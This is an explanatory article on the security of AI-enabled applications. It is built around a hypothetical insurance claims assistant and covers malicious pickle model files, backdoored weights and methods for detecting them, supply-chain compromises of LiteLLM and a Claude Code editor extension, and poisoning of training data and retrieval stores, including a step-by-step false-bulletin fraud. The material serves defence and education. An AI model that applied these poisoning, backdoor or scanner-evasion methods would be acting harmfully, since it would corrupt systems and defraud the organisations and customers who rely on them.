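# Cybersecurity risks of AI systems and security education for the developers who build with them

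## How an AI-enabled application is built and where it can be attacked

AI security is the part of computer security that deals with software containing a machine-learning model. An AI-enabled application is any program that uses such a model for part of its work, such as a spam filter, a system that flags suspicious card payments, or a customer-service chatbot. Attackers can get into it as they would any program, through stolen passwords or unpatched flaws. They can also attack it through the model, the data used to train it, and the documents and systems that developers connect to it. Security education aims to reduce these risks by teaching developers to design, write and test such applications differently. Developers here include data scientists and machine-learning engineers as well as software engineers.

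A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and code that uses them to turn an input into an output. A training program runs through a body of data, often many times, and adjusts the weights until the model's predictions come close to the desired ones. A language model takes in text and produces more text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Most companies that use a language model did not train it. Google's *Secure AI Development Primer* explains that application developers can call a model over a network, buy one, or download one from a public hub such as Hugging Face, and that even within one organisation, different teams usually train the models and build the applications.

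### One claim, step by step

A home insurer that receives claims by email might have its developers build a claims assistant. The assistant reads each email, retrieves the relevant policy documents and sends both to a language model hosted by an outside company. The assistant then either proposes a payment to a human claims handler or makes the payment itself.

The German insurer Allianz has real systems similar to both versions. Its *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes Project Nemo, which has handled Australian claims for food spoiled in power cuts since July 2025. Seven agents (language models that can call tools and act in other systems over several steps) check the cover, the weather, signs of fraud and the amount due, and a person makes the payment decision. By contrast, Allianz's German pet insurance business processed 49.7% of claims fully automatically in 2025,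 according to its *For People. For Pets. For Trust*. Software extracts the text of uploaded invoices, models compare fields such as the date and policy number with the policy data, and staff handle uncertain cases.

Suppose a customer of the imaginary insurer writes that her washing machine has flooded the kitchen. She attaches a plumber's invoice for €1,840, and her policy has a €250 deductible.

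1. The assistant fetches the email, and a library from an open-source project extracts the text of the PDF invoice. Outside text enters here, and so does outside code.

2. The assistant looks up the customer's record and searches a store of policy wordings, repair price lists and handlers' notes for passages that bear on the claim. This lookup is retrieval. The search relies on a small model that a developer downloaded from a public hub, so outside weights run on the insurer's own machines. The price lists come from a contractor and count as outside data.

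3. Another outside library, which passes material between the components, joins everything into one long text: the developers' standing instructions (the system prompt), the retrieved passages, the email and the invoice.

4. The assistant sends this text to the hosted model, with a secret key that identifies the insurer. The supplier's weights determine the reply, and behind them stands all the training data that the supplier gathered. The insurer can inspect neither. Meanwhile the customer's personal details travel out to the supplier.

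5. The reply comes back in a form that a program can process: the policy covers the damage, pay €1,590 to the account on file. It may instead contain a request for another lookup. The assistant then performs the lookup, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This loop makes the assistant an agent.

6. The proposal appears on a handler's screen or, in the other version, the assistant calls the payment service. The insurer stores the exchange, and the supplier may do so too. If the insurer later adjusts a model on its stored claims, the customer's email becomes training data.

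These entry points differ greatly in how much effort they take to attack. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attackers of generative models by what they control: the training data, the model, the resources that the model takes in at run time, or only the ability to send it queries. An attacker who wants to change the hosted model's weights has to get into the supplier's systems or corrupt its training data, but can put text in front of the model by sending an email. Strangers who write to a claims inbox also have a financial reason to mislead the insurer. PYMNTS's *Insurance Claims Lose the Paper Chase as AI Gets to Work* reports that a claims system at the reinsurer Swiss Re generated over 1,000 fraud alerts in its first year, though an alert does not necessarily mean fraud.

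### What there is to damage

Security specialists check whether a system protects confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only authorised people see the information. The claims assistant handles addresses, bank details and sometimes medical bills. Confidentiality can fail simply because retrieval returns a note from the wrong customer's file, no check catches it, and the reply quotes it. Stored exchanges can also leak. Google points out that inputs to a language model can be much longer than ordinary web queries and may contain whole emails, that applications may store them with the replies, and that the supplier's service may keep separate logs. A thief may find such a log easier to reach than the customer database. The supplier also has to keep the model's weights secret, and an attacker can try to reconstruct them from the replies to a large number of calls.

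Integrity means that nobody can improperly alter or destroy information. For AI systems, NIST extends the idea to attacks that make a system produce the output an attacker wants. Integrity violations at the insurer would include a changed account number in a customer record, altered policy wording in the document store, and an invoice with hidden text that leads the model to report a larger total.

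Availability means timely and reliable access. The assistant loses it when the supplier's service goes down, or when someone fills the mailbox with long attachments that each take money and computing time to process. The loss does the most harm after a storm, when claims pile up. The obvious response to a suspected integrity failure is to switch the assistant off, but that also makes it unavailable, so the choice is difficult.

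For generative models, NIST adds the attackers' aim of getting past restrictions to make the model produce harmful material. This matters a great deal to model suppliers but fairly little to a claims department.

Whether the assistant only proposes a payment or also makes it matters most when integrity fails. A handler who catches a wrong proposal loses a few minutes, but a wrong payment is already in someone's account. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, sorts uses of agents into four tiers of risk and places the management of financial accounts in the second highest, where harm is significant but recoverable. That seems right for one wrong payment, but less clearly so for a fault that repeats across every claim processed in a weekend.

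Human approval is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Syed and colleagues name approval fatigue and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer, as typical problems of designs that keep a person in the loop. Allianz says that in its Project Nemo, one agent summarizes all the agents' decisions for the human. A claims handler who relied only on that summary would have no independent evidence to check the decisions against, and an email that misled the agents could distort the summary too. Allianz also trains its staff to challenge recommendations and uses dashboards to compare the system's outputs with actual claim outcomes. This comparison should be better at exposing a pattern of bad payments than at stopping the first one.

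### What differs from ordinary software

A conventional claims program would contain explicit rules, such as paying the invoice less the customer's share when a pipe bursts and the policy covers water damage. A reviewer can read such a rule and a tester can check it. In the claims assistant, much of this behaviour comes from the model's weights, which are learned from data. Anyone who can plant material in that data can therefore change what the application does without touching its code, an attack called data poisoning.

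Google advises developers to treat a model as a program, since any change to it can have large and unpredictable effects, but a model has too many weights for anyone to analyse by hand. It may reply differently to the same email on different occasions, so developers have to test whether its behaviour stays within an acceptable range, instead of testing for one exact output as they normally would. Google estimates that a complex fix to a model, with new data and retraining, can take weeks or months, and suggests that developers meanwhile intercept the problematic inputs and outputs. An insurer that rents its model has to wait for the supplier to retrain it. Cryptographers can prove some of their methods safe under stated conditions, but NIST notes that the widely used learning algorithms have no such proofs and that developers adopt many defences because they appear to work in practice, which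 leaves them open to new attacks.

The other large difference arises when the assistant combines its instructions and the customer's email into one text. NIST traces many weaknesses of language-model applications to the model receiving data and instructions through the same channel. Web developers know a similar flaw as SQL injection, in which an attacker types part of a database command into a form and a careless program pastes it into the command it runs. Programs can dependably prevent this by sending the database the command and the user's values separately, but language models have no equally dependable remedy. Syed and colleagues write that current models do not reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted text, which makes prompt injection possible. In a prompt injection, the model follows instructions in text that it was given only to process.

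### What stays the same

Most of the claims assistant is ordinary software and can fail in the same ways. A developer might leave the supplier's key in a public code repository, the document store might accept a default password, or the PDF library might have a known flaw that nobody has patched. An attacker who can log in to the payment service doesn't need to manipulate the model. Google treats access control, network security, vulnerability management and the integrity of the software supply chain as essential with or without AI. The supply chain is everything that goes into an application from others, which now includes models and datasets as well as packages and tools.

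Ordinary controls also limit the damage when the model fails. The insurer's payment service can reject any payment that exceeds €2,000 or goes to an account other than the one in the customer's record, whatever text the model has produced. The assistant's login can let it read policy documents but not edit or delete them. This follows the principle of least privilege, which is to give a component only the access its task requires. NIST recommends treating the model as an untrusted component when designing applications, so that an attacker who controls its output gains little. Existing techniques are enough to do this, but the developer has to consider which actions the model's output could trigger.

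### Who decides what, and what teaching could change

Responsibility for the claims assistant is divided among several parties. Insurers often rely on outside suppliers for the model. Allianz, for example, announced a partnership with the AI company Anthropic in January 2026. The parties below correspond roughly to roles in the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), which allows one organisation to hold several roles.

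| Party | For the claims assistant | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | The company that trains and hosts the language model | The weights, the training data, the supplier's own logs, the timing of model updates |
| Application developer | The insurer's software team or a contractor | What goes into the model's input, which libraries and downloaded models the assistant uses, what a reply can trigger |
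| Operator | The claims and IT departments | Payment limits, accounts and keys, monitoring, the decision to switch the assistant off |
| Data owner | The departments in charge of customer records and policy documents | Who may read or edit them, and what may leave the company |

The insurer's developers decide how much harm a bad reply from the model can do, although training them will not change the model's weights, which are on the supplier's servers.

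Employers use "security education" to mean both awareness programmes and security training. Awareness programmes are meant to help staff in general notice threats, for example through an annual online course or a simulated phishing email that records who clicks. Security training teaches developers to design, write or test software more securely. NIST's *Building a Cybersecurity and Privacy Learning Program* (2024), a guide for US federal agencies, makes a similar distinction. It defines awareness as the ability to recognise and avoid behaviour that could compromise security, and training as instruction for specific job functions, designed to change what employees know and how they work. For systems with poor design or missing patches, NIST prescribes topic-based and role-based training for practitioners. It also warns that organisations use the terms inconsistently, and its own glossary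 uses "awareness training" for the basic course that everybody takes. A company that reports that all its staff completed awareness training may not have taught any of its developers to build software more securely.

Awareness programmes teach claims handlers to be wary of attachments from strangers, but the claims assistant has to open every attachment before a handler sees it. Whether a malicious invoice can then cause a payment depends on what developers allowed the model to trigger and which checks they built outside it, choices they made months earlier. Awareness training still has some value for developers, since one who types a password into a phishing page can undo many of the protections they designed.

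Teaching developers can remove at most the risk that depends on their decisions, which excludes any mistakes made by the supplier of a rented model. How much of that risk a course removes depends on whether developers build differently once they are back at work with a deadline. The insurer would also have to ask whether it could have had the same protection for less money by giving its developers a payment service that already refuses unknown accounts.

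## How compromised models and software components harm an application

The claims assistant relies on outside libraries and a downloaded search model, and its developers use a code editor with third-party extensions. An attacker who alters any of these before it reaches the insurer can attack the insurer without sending it a malicious email.

### Model files that run code

Many model files use pickle, Python's format for saving objects. A pickle file is a sequence of instructions that Python follows to rebuild the saved object. Python can rebuild some objects only by calling the function that creates them, so one instruction finds a function by name and another calls it with values from the file. But the format does not limit which function a file may name, so an attacker can choose one that runs commands on the computer that loads the file.

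The command runs as soon as a program loads the file, before the model processes any input. It has the same access as the program, which in the claims assistant includes the policy store and the secret key for the hosted model. Python's documentation warns never to load pickle data from an untrusted source.

Safetensors, a format from the model hub Hugging Face, stores a model's weights without executable instructions. Each file starts with a header that lists every block of weights by name, number type, shape and position. The rest of the file is numbers, which the loader copies into memory without running any code from the file. The security firm Trail of Bits audited the format's software in 2023 and found no flaw that would let a file run code. But some models also need custom Python code, which the publisher stores next to the weights. A developer who loads such a model with the `trust_remote_code`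 option enabled in Hugging Face's library runs that code, even if the weights are in safetensors format.

*PickleBall* (Kellas, Christou and colleagues, 2025) found that 44.9% of popular models on Hugging Face still used pickle. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, the widely used machine-learning library PyTorch has by default refused pickle files that call functions outside a short permitted list. This is an improvement, but the same study found that restrictive loading rules blocked 15% of the pickle models, and a developer who gets the error message can turn the restriction off with one argument. In April 2025, PyTorch's maintainers also disclosed that in version 2.5.1 and earlier, a crafted file could run code even with the restriction on.

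Hugging Face scans uploaded files. A scanner such as Picklescan lists the functions that a pickle file names, without running the file, and compares them with a list of dangerous functions. It misses harmful functions that are not on the list, and it can miss a harmful file that it cannot fully read. In February 2025 the security firm ReversingLabs described two malicious models on Hugging Face that Picklescan did not flag. The uploader had compressed them in an unusual way and broken the instruction sequence just after the harmful part. Python carries out pickle instructions as it reads them, so the harmful part ran before Python reached the break. ReversingLabs thought the uploader was probably testing the technique rather than attacking anyone.

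Counts of bad files depend on what is included. Protect AI, which scans the hub for Hugging Face, reported in April 2025 that it had checked 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. Many of these will be harmless, since legitimate models can also contain functions that an attacker could misuse. The security company JFrog looked for models that carried malicious code and had found only about 100 in early 2024. Neither number gives the chance that a particular download is malicious, because downloads are concentrated on a small share of the models.

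Developers often introduce this risk with a single line of code that loads a model by name, in whatever format and version the hub currently offers. The insurer's developers could instead require safetensors, specify the exact version and take the model from a publisher they can identify. If only a pickle file exists, they can convert it to safetensors on a machine with no network connection and no stored passwords, then copy over only the converted file. Any malicious code in the pickle file would still run on that machine, but it could not steal passwords or send data out.

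### Weights with a hidden trigger

A model's weights can do harm even when the file contains no code. They can hold a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. To plant one, the attacker trains the model on ordinary examples mixed with others, often surprisingly few, that pair the trigger with the desired behaviour. Suppose someone did this to the insurer's search model and uploaded it under a plausible name. The search model would find the right policy passages for almost every claim. But when a claim contained the trigger, such as an odd phrase, it would rank the policy's exclusions last, and the hosted model would never receive the passage that rules out payment.

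Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg demonstrated a backdoor attack in *BadNets* (2017) with a network that recognises street signs. The network did well on ordinary signs but mistook stop signs for speed limit signs when they had a small sticker on them. After the researchers retrained it on Swedish signs, the sticker still lowered its accuracy by 25% on average. Developers therefore can't assume that retraining a downloaded model on their own data will remove a backdoor.

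Accuracy tests miss backdoors because they use ordinary inputs. If the insurer tests the search model on 10,000 old claims and none contains the trigger phrase, a backdoored model can score as well as a clean one. Testing every possible trigger is impractical. A vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces allows 125 trillion triggers of three pieces (50,000³), which would take about 4,000 years to test at a thousand per second.

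Researchers look instead for traces that backdoor training leaves in a model. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) searches for the attacker's desired output rather than the trigger. A model trained to give one fixed reply to a trigger also tends to complete that reply once given its first word, even without the trigger. The program therefore tries each word piece as the start of a reply and flags the model if it continues one with unusually high probability, whatever the prompt. This takes tens of thousands of attempts instead of trillions. The method outperformed five earlier ones on 153 language models.

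In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) search for triggers in the training text that a language model has memorised. They get the model to reproduce some of this text, then check whether any fragment changes the model's internal activity and output in the way that triggers typically do. They found working triggers in 36 of 41 models with a fixed malicious reply, and in five of six that wrote insecure code. The method raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models.

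These are good results, but the researchers tested only for known, fairly simple backdoors with a definite trigger phrase. Zero false alarms in 13 models is also compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about one in five, which would be far too high for screening a hub with more than a million models. Detection also has a theoretical limit. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of the model's answers will find. For some kinds of model, inspecting the weights doesn't help either.

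Jaushin Lee, who runs the security company Zentera Systems, says in Help Net Security's *AI supply chain risk is showing up in developer workflows first* that manipulated weights exist mainly in research and conference demonstrations, while most real incidents involve developers' everyday tools and package repositories. This is one vendor's impression, and attacks that ordinary tests can't detect would rarely be reported. Still, reducing the risk takes little effort. A backdoor usually gets in when developers choose a copy of a model that a stranger has adapted or compressed. If the insurer downloads the model from the organisation that trained it, fewer people will have had a chance to tamper with the weights. The insurer depends on checks outside the model to limit the remaining risk, such as a payment service that refuses unknown accounts.

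### The LiteLLM packages

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets an application call language models from many companies in the same way. The insurer's developers could easily have picked it to reach their hosted model. It is an attractive target because the applications that use it hold secret keys to those models, and because so many applications use it. Developers and their automated systems install it 15 to 20 million times a week, according to the *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the public registry for Python packages.

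Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) links the March 2026 attack on LiteLLM to a campaign that a group known as TeamPCP began on 19 March by compromising the security scanner Trivy. LiteLLM's automated build process ran Trivy without pinning it to a specific version. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, say they believe a tampered copy of the scanner stole the credentials for publishing new releases. The scanner could access them because all the build steps shared one environment, where the credentials were permanently stored as environment variables, settings that any program running there can read.

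At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, followed soon afterwards by 1.82.8. They did not change the public source code. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the added code searched for cloud and database passwords, environment variables and SSH keys (files used to log in to other machines), then encrypted what it found and sent it to a web domain that resembled LiteLLM's own. Version 1.82.8 also contained a file that Python runs whenever it starts. NHS Digital warned in an alert that the malware could therefore run even if no program used LiteLLM.

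LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI reports 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and NHS Digital's times add up to almost three hours. PyPI runs the registry, and its figure also fits the number of downloads better. It counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two versions, but at LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, 40 minutes would have produced only about 68,000 installations of all versions combined.

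The number of victims is much less certain. The OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports more than 2,500 affected organisations and 434,000 affected software pipelines. The entry is labelled as AI-generated, and its pipeline count is more than three times PyPI's download count. Local copies of the package could explain some of the gap, but these figures need better support before anyone relies on them.

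Whether a team installed the malware depended largely on whether it had pinned LiteLLM, which means specifying an exact version. Without a pin, a developer who installs LiteLLM from PyPI gets the newest version. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of installations were unpinned. Teams that had pinned an earlier version kept receiving that version, and LiteLLM says its official container image, a ready-made package of the gateway and everything it needs, was unaffected for the same reason. Some developers who had never chosen LiteLLM were also at risk because other libraries, including frameworks for building agents, install it as a component. Developers therefore have to pin these indirect components too.

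Developers can also do without some packages. In May 2026, attackers published a malicious version of `mistralai`, a Python library for calling the French company Mistral's models, along with more than 170 JavaScript packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* on that attack explains that LiteLLM was safe because it calls Mistral's service directly over the network without installing the library. Coding assistants, however, tend to encourage developers to add packages. Lee describes a campaign called Phantom Raven, in which attackers collect the names of nonexistent packages that language models include in code, then register those names with malware inside. A developer or coding agent that installs the suggested package without checking that it is a real, established project gets the malware.

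### The Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and its users can add extensions from Cursor's marketplace. On 29 October 2026, this marketplace distributed a tampered copy of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code* reported the next day that, according to Cursor, the tampered copy was available from 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time and affected up to 5,000 users.

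The attackers reached the marketplace through a chain of stolen credentials, which Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code* sets out from Cursor's disclosure:

1. Cursor had given an access key to Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for others, and Fireworks exposed it.

2. With this key, the attackers copied records of users' sessions with Cursor's coding agent from a shared storage area. Some of the records contained passwords or keys.

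3. Those opened several of Cursor's internal tools, where the attackers found more credentials.

4. They used one of these to put the tampered extension on the marketplace's cache, the store of copies from which users download.

In its incident update, quoted in Rojas's *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (2026), Cursor confirmed the last step. Cursor and several other editors rely on Open VSX, a public registry of extensions operated by the Eclipse Foundation. In March, the foundation's *Open VSX Registry surpasses 300 million monthly downloads* (2026) had announced checks for impersonation and known malicious patterns. Those checks run before publication, so they would not have covered a file that someone later placed on Cursor's cache. The security firm Phorion reported finding the malicious version on Open VSX itself, but Ax Sharma of Manifold Security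 disputed this, and Cursor's later account supports him.

Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reports Phorion's analysis of the malicious code, which ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension, without a click from the user. The code added the attackers' SSH key to the keys allowed to log in to the machine, connected to their server and set itself to restart after a reboot. It also sent them the names, but not the values, of up to 40 environment variables that looked like passwords or keys. An attacker with access to a developer's laptop at the insurer might change the claims assistant's code directly.

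The damage was limited because the attackers could log in only if the machine accepted SSH connections. Turning these on requires administrator rights, which the extension lacked on most Mac and Windows computers, and a faulty check in the malware made it skip this step on many Macs. The key and the startup scripts still ended up on those machines, and uninstalling the extension does not remove them. Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026) reports that Cursor told affected developers to isolate suspect machines and replace every credential stored on them.

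A careful developer would have noticed nothing odd before installing this extension. The name and publisher were right, and the version numbers, 2.1.312 and 2.1.313, looked like a routine update. Anthropic had not been breached. Sharma said that "checking the publisher name doesn't help when the publisher is real", and he recommends watching what an extension does once it runs. Developers can also decide in advance not to let their editors install new versions on the day they appear, although many probably don't think of an automatic update as a decision.

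### What a hash proves

A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. Any change to the file changes the hash. Developers can record the hashes of all their packages and models, and their installation program can then reject any file whose hash differs. PyPI recommends doing this with a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every component, including indirect dependencies. It points out that the common command `pip freeze` records only names and versions, so a team that uses it may wrongly believe it has this protection.

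A matching hash proves that a file is the same one the developer recorded, but not that the recorded file was safe. Someone who created a lock file at noon UTC on 24 March could have recorded the hash of the malicious LiteLLM version, and every later check of that version would have passed. A backdoored model also matches its hash if the publisher planted the backdoor before uploading the model. The source of the hash matters too, because an attacker who can replace the file on a download server may be able to replace the hash next to it.

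Provenance checks give evidence of where a file came from. After the attack, LiteLLM compared 20 earlier PyPI releases with their source code and found that they matched. The same comparison would have exposed the two malicious versions, because the added code was not in the public source. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, from Mozilla.ai, presents this mismatch between source code and package as the main lesson of the case. Few application developers will compare hundreds of packages by hand, so the check has to be automatic.

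PyPI has a feature called Trusted Publishers, which lets a project register the build service that is allowed to publish its packages. The service receives a short-lived credential instead of a permanent one. PyPI can also attach an attestation, a signed statement that shows which build process produced a package. LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishers after the attack. If it had already been using attestations, the two malicious versions would have lacked them, because the attackers bypassed the build process. Users would still have had to check for the attestations, though, and an attacker who gets inside the build process can produce malware with a valid one. For a model, a signature can show who published the weights but not whether the training data was clean.

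Waiting is a simpler protection, and of all these measures it probably gives the most protection for the effort. PyPI suggests setting the package installer to ignore anything published in the last three days. PyPI quarantined LiteLLM after two and a half hours and Telnyx, another package hit by the same campaign, after less than four, while the Cursor extension lasted 11 hours. A three-day delay would have avoided all three. Because the delay also holds back urgent fixes, PyPI recommends combining it with a tool that finds known flaws and lets security updates through immediately. But the delay works only if someone else spots the malware in the meantime. Users sent PyPI 13 reports about LiteLLM, and if everyone waited, PyPI would depend more on the researchers who scan new packages. Attackers might also write malware that stays inactive for a week.

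Any of these checks can fail, so developers also need to limit what a bad component can reach. The consultancy Thoughtworks recommends running coding tools without administrator rights, in environments that restrict their access to files, passwords and the network. Dholakia and Jaff have begun to move LiteLLM's tests, security scans and publishing into isolated environments. If these had been separate in March, the tampered scanner could still have run, but it would have had no publishing credentials to steal.

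## How poisoned data changes what a system does

An attacker can also change how the claims assistant behaves even if every package and model file is as its publisher released it. The assistant's models learn from data and look data up, and the insurer has less control over who writes that data than over who writes its code. Attackers can poison four kinds of data: the text a model first learns from, the examples a company later uses to adjust it, the documents it retrieves, and the notes an agent keeps for itself.

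### Who can write to each

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of a language model's training. The supplier gathers most of the text from the public web, so in principle anyone with a website can contribute, and the insurer has no control over this. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by Carlini and others that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would make up about 0.27% of one typical training dataset. NYU Langone, a New York hospital whose researchers study medical models, describes fake articles hidden from visitors in a web page's code and timed to appear when programs collect training text.

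Fine-tuning trains a model further for a particular job on a smaller set of examples, such as the insurer's stored claims. Customers, claims handlers and any contractor who labels the examples all write part of this data. Google warns that users who rate a model's answers can also poison later training by deliberately rewarding wrong ones.

A false document can influence replies as soon as the search index includes it, without any model training. At the insurer, everyone with write access to the document store can add one, and so can the contractor that supplies the price lists. Customers can also introduce false text if handlers paste parts of their emails into notes.

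Some agents also keep a memory between sessions, such as a note that a certain repair firm charges by the hour. The agent writes these notes from what it has read, so a stranger may be able to influence them by sending it an email, without logging in. Syed and colleagues warn that such a memory can carry compromised information from one session into the next.

### A fixed number of documents

Earlier experiments on pretraining gave the attacker a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. If attackers needed a fixed share, larger models would be harder to poison, because they train on more text. Souly and colleagues tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Half received about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, so the larger ones saw far more text. The rest, all from the two smallest sizes, received half or twice as many tokens per weight,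 to check whether the amount of clean text mattered.

The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the models' training text. Each document began with an ordinary passage, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in several hundred random tokens. They wanted to plant a backdoor that would make a model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. This failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The models still wrote normally when the trigger was absent.

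A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. Dividing by the size of the dataset gives the poisoned share:

| Tokens in the training data | Documents needed for a 0.1% share | Share that 250 documents make up |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion (600 million weights) | about 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 260 billion (13 billion weights) | about 155,000 | 0.00016% |
| 2 trillion | about 1.2 million | 0.00002% |

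The last row extrapolates beyond the experiment only to show how far the two assumptions diverge. Attackers' work grows in proportion to the dataset if they must poison a fixed share of it, but stays the same if they need only a fixed number of poisoned samples. A larger dataset also gives them more places to publish those samples.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model so that a trigger would make it comply with harmful requests. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. An insurer therefore can't rely on a large archive of honest claims to dilute a few poisoned ones. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) found that larger models learned harmful behaviour from poisoned fine-tuning data more quickly than smaller ones.

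The backdoor in the pretraining study made models produce gibberish, which is easy to measure but of little use to a fraudster. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour such as writing insecure code. The researchers did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into a helpful assistant. In another experiment, they planted a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, then continued training on clean text. The backdoor faded, but slowly and unevenly. Anthropic also argues that getting any poisoned documents into a training dataset is harder for attackers than producing enough of them.

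### False facts without a trigger

An attacker can make a model spread a falsehood without using a trigger. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Alber and colleagues at New York University planted false medical articles in the Pile, a public dataset for training language models. According to TechSpot, they used GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to write the articles, which covered 60 topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications.

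Tangermann, in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, quotes the researchers' main finding that replacing 1 million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content in the model's output by 4.8%. This took 2,000 articles, which cost US$5 to generate. The rise is modest, and the headline's claim that the whole model "becomes compromised" overstates it. More worryingly, the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on five standard medical benchmarks, and further training on instructions did not repair them, as TechSpot reports.

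The researchers estimated that the same attack on a model trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles and cost less than US$100. This estimate assumes that the articles must make up a fixed share of the training data, so 20 times the data needs 20 times the articles. If a fixed number were enough, the attack would still need only 2,000 articles, or 0.00005% of the data.

To spread false claims about vaccines, an attacker probably needs to poison a fixed share of the training data rather than a fixed number of documents. These claims compete with accurate articles on the same subject, and a larger dataset contains more of those. An unusual trigger phrase, by contrast, appears almost nowhere else in the training data, so extra clean text does little to counteract the poisoned documents. No experiment has settled the question at that scale, but even the higher estimate would cost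 an attacker little.

### Documents planted in a search

Poisoning a document store is more direct. The search model converts the question and each passage into vectors, lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It then sends the language model the few passages whose vectors are most similar to the question's. A planted passage therefore has to be among those few and also lead the language model to give the false answer.

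Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, tested such passages on 100 factual questions per database, such as who runs a certain company. For each question, they chose a wrong answer and added five short texts supporting it to a database of 2,681,468 Wikipedia texts. The system gave the chosen wrong answer to 97% of the questions. The rate was 99% with a database of 5.2 million texts and 91% with one of 8.8 million. The attackers could not read the database or query the search model or the language model.

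Both requirements mattered. In the first database, texts that only repeated the question ranked high but produced the wrong answer just 3% of the time. Texts that argued for the wrong answer but weren't fitted to the question produced it 69% of the time.

The experiment favored the attacker in one respect. The researchers planted five texts per question, the system retrieved five, and 96% of the retrieved texts were planted. The language model therefore received hardly any unpoisoned text that could have contradicted the false answer. *ToxicRAG* (2026) studies the harder case of one planted document per question. *UniC-RAG* (2025) spreads the attack over many questions. Its 100 planted texts among millions achieved over 90% success across a set of 2,000 questions, for which Zou and colleagues' method would need 10,000 texts.

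These success rates may not carry over to working systems. *Confundo* (2026) points out that real systems split documents into chunks before indexing them, which weakens many earlier attacks. A team that tests its own system with one of those attacks could wrongly conclude that the system is safe, because an attacker can design documents that still work after being split. *Poisoning the Neighborhood* (2026) adds that experiments usually search the whole database exactly, while large systems use faster, approximate searches, and that experiments cover too few of the ways people might ask about a topic.

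### One false policy bulletin

Suppose the insurer's policy covers sudden leaks but excludes slow ones, which can rot a floor over several months.

1. The contractor that supplies repair price lists uploads them with a login that can write to the whole document store. An attacker steals the login and adds a one-page bulletin. It states that from 1 September slow leaks from household appliances count as sudden water damage, that no deductible applies, and that this replaces the earlier wording.

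2. Overnight, a program splits the bulletin into passages and adds them to the search index. Nobody reads it.

3. An accomplice with an ordinary policy claims €1,840 for a kitchen floor that rotted under a dripping washing machine. The correct payment is zero.

4. The search ranks the bulletin near the top because it deals with exactly this kind of damage. The real exclusion may come up too, or it may sit in a long list of other exclusions and rank too low.

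5. The language model follows the bulletin, which presents itself as the newer rule, and proposes to pay €1,840.

6. The payment service checks the proposal. The amount is below the €2,000 limit and the account is the one in the customer's record, so it pays.

Every component has worked as its developers intended. The bulletin contains a false statement about the cover but, unlike a prompt injection, no instruction to the model. The fifth step is also realistic. *ToxicRAG* builds its planted documents around an announced change in the facts that several sources supposedly confirm.

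A human handler might not stop the payment either, since the proposal cites a document that really is in the store. Honest customers with slow leaks will also receive money, so the accomplice's claim won't stand out. The error can spread if the agent saves to its memory that slow leaks are covered, or if the insurer later fine-tunes a model on these claims.

### Experiments and real cases

Most of the evidence on poisoning comes from experiments like these. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes one well-known case in a deployed system, a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter that learned from its conversations. Users sent it abusive messages, and within 24 hours it was posting abuse. The attack showed how quickly users can corrupt a system that trains on whatever they send, but it was crude and everyone could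 see the result.

A quieter attack might never enter the record, because the insurer would probably blame the payment for the rotten floor on a model error or an outdated document. The small number of known cases is therefore weak evidence that poisoning is rare, though it doesn't show that poisoning is common. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* describes instructions hidden in retrieved text as often more pressing than data poisoning for deployed retrieval systems and agents. That priority seems sensible for the insurer too, especially since some controls help against both.

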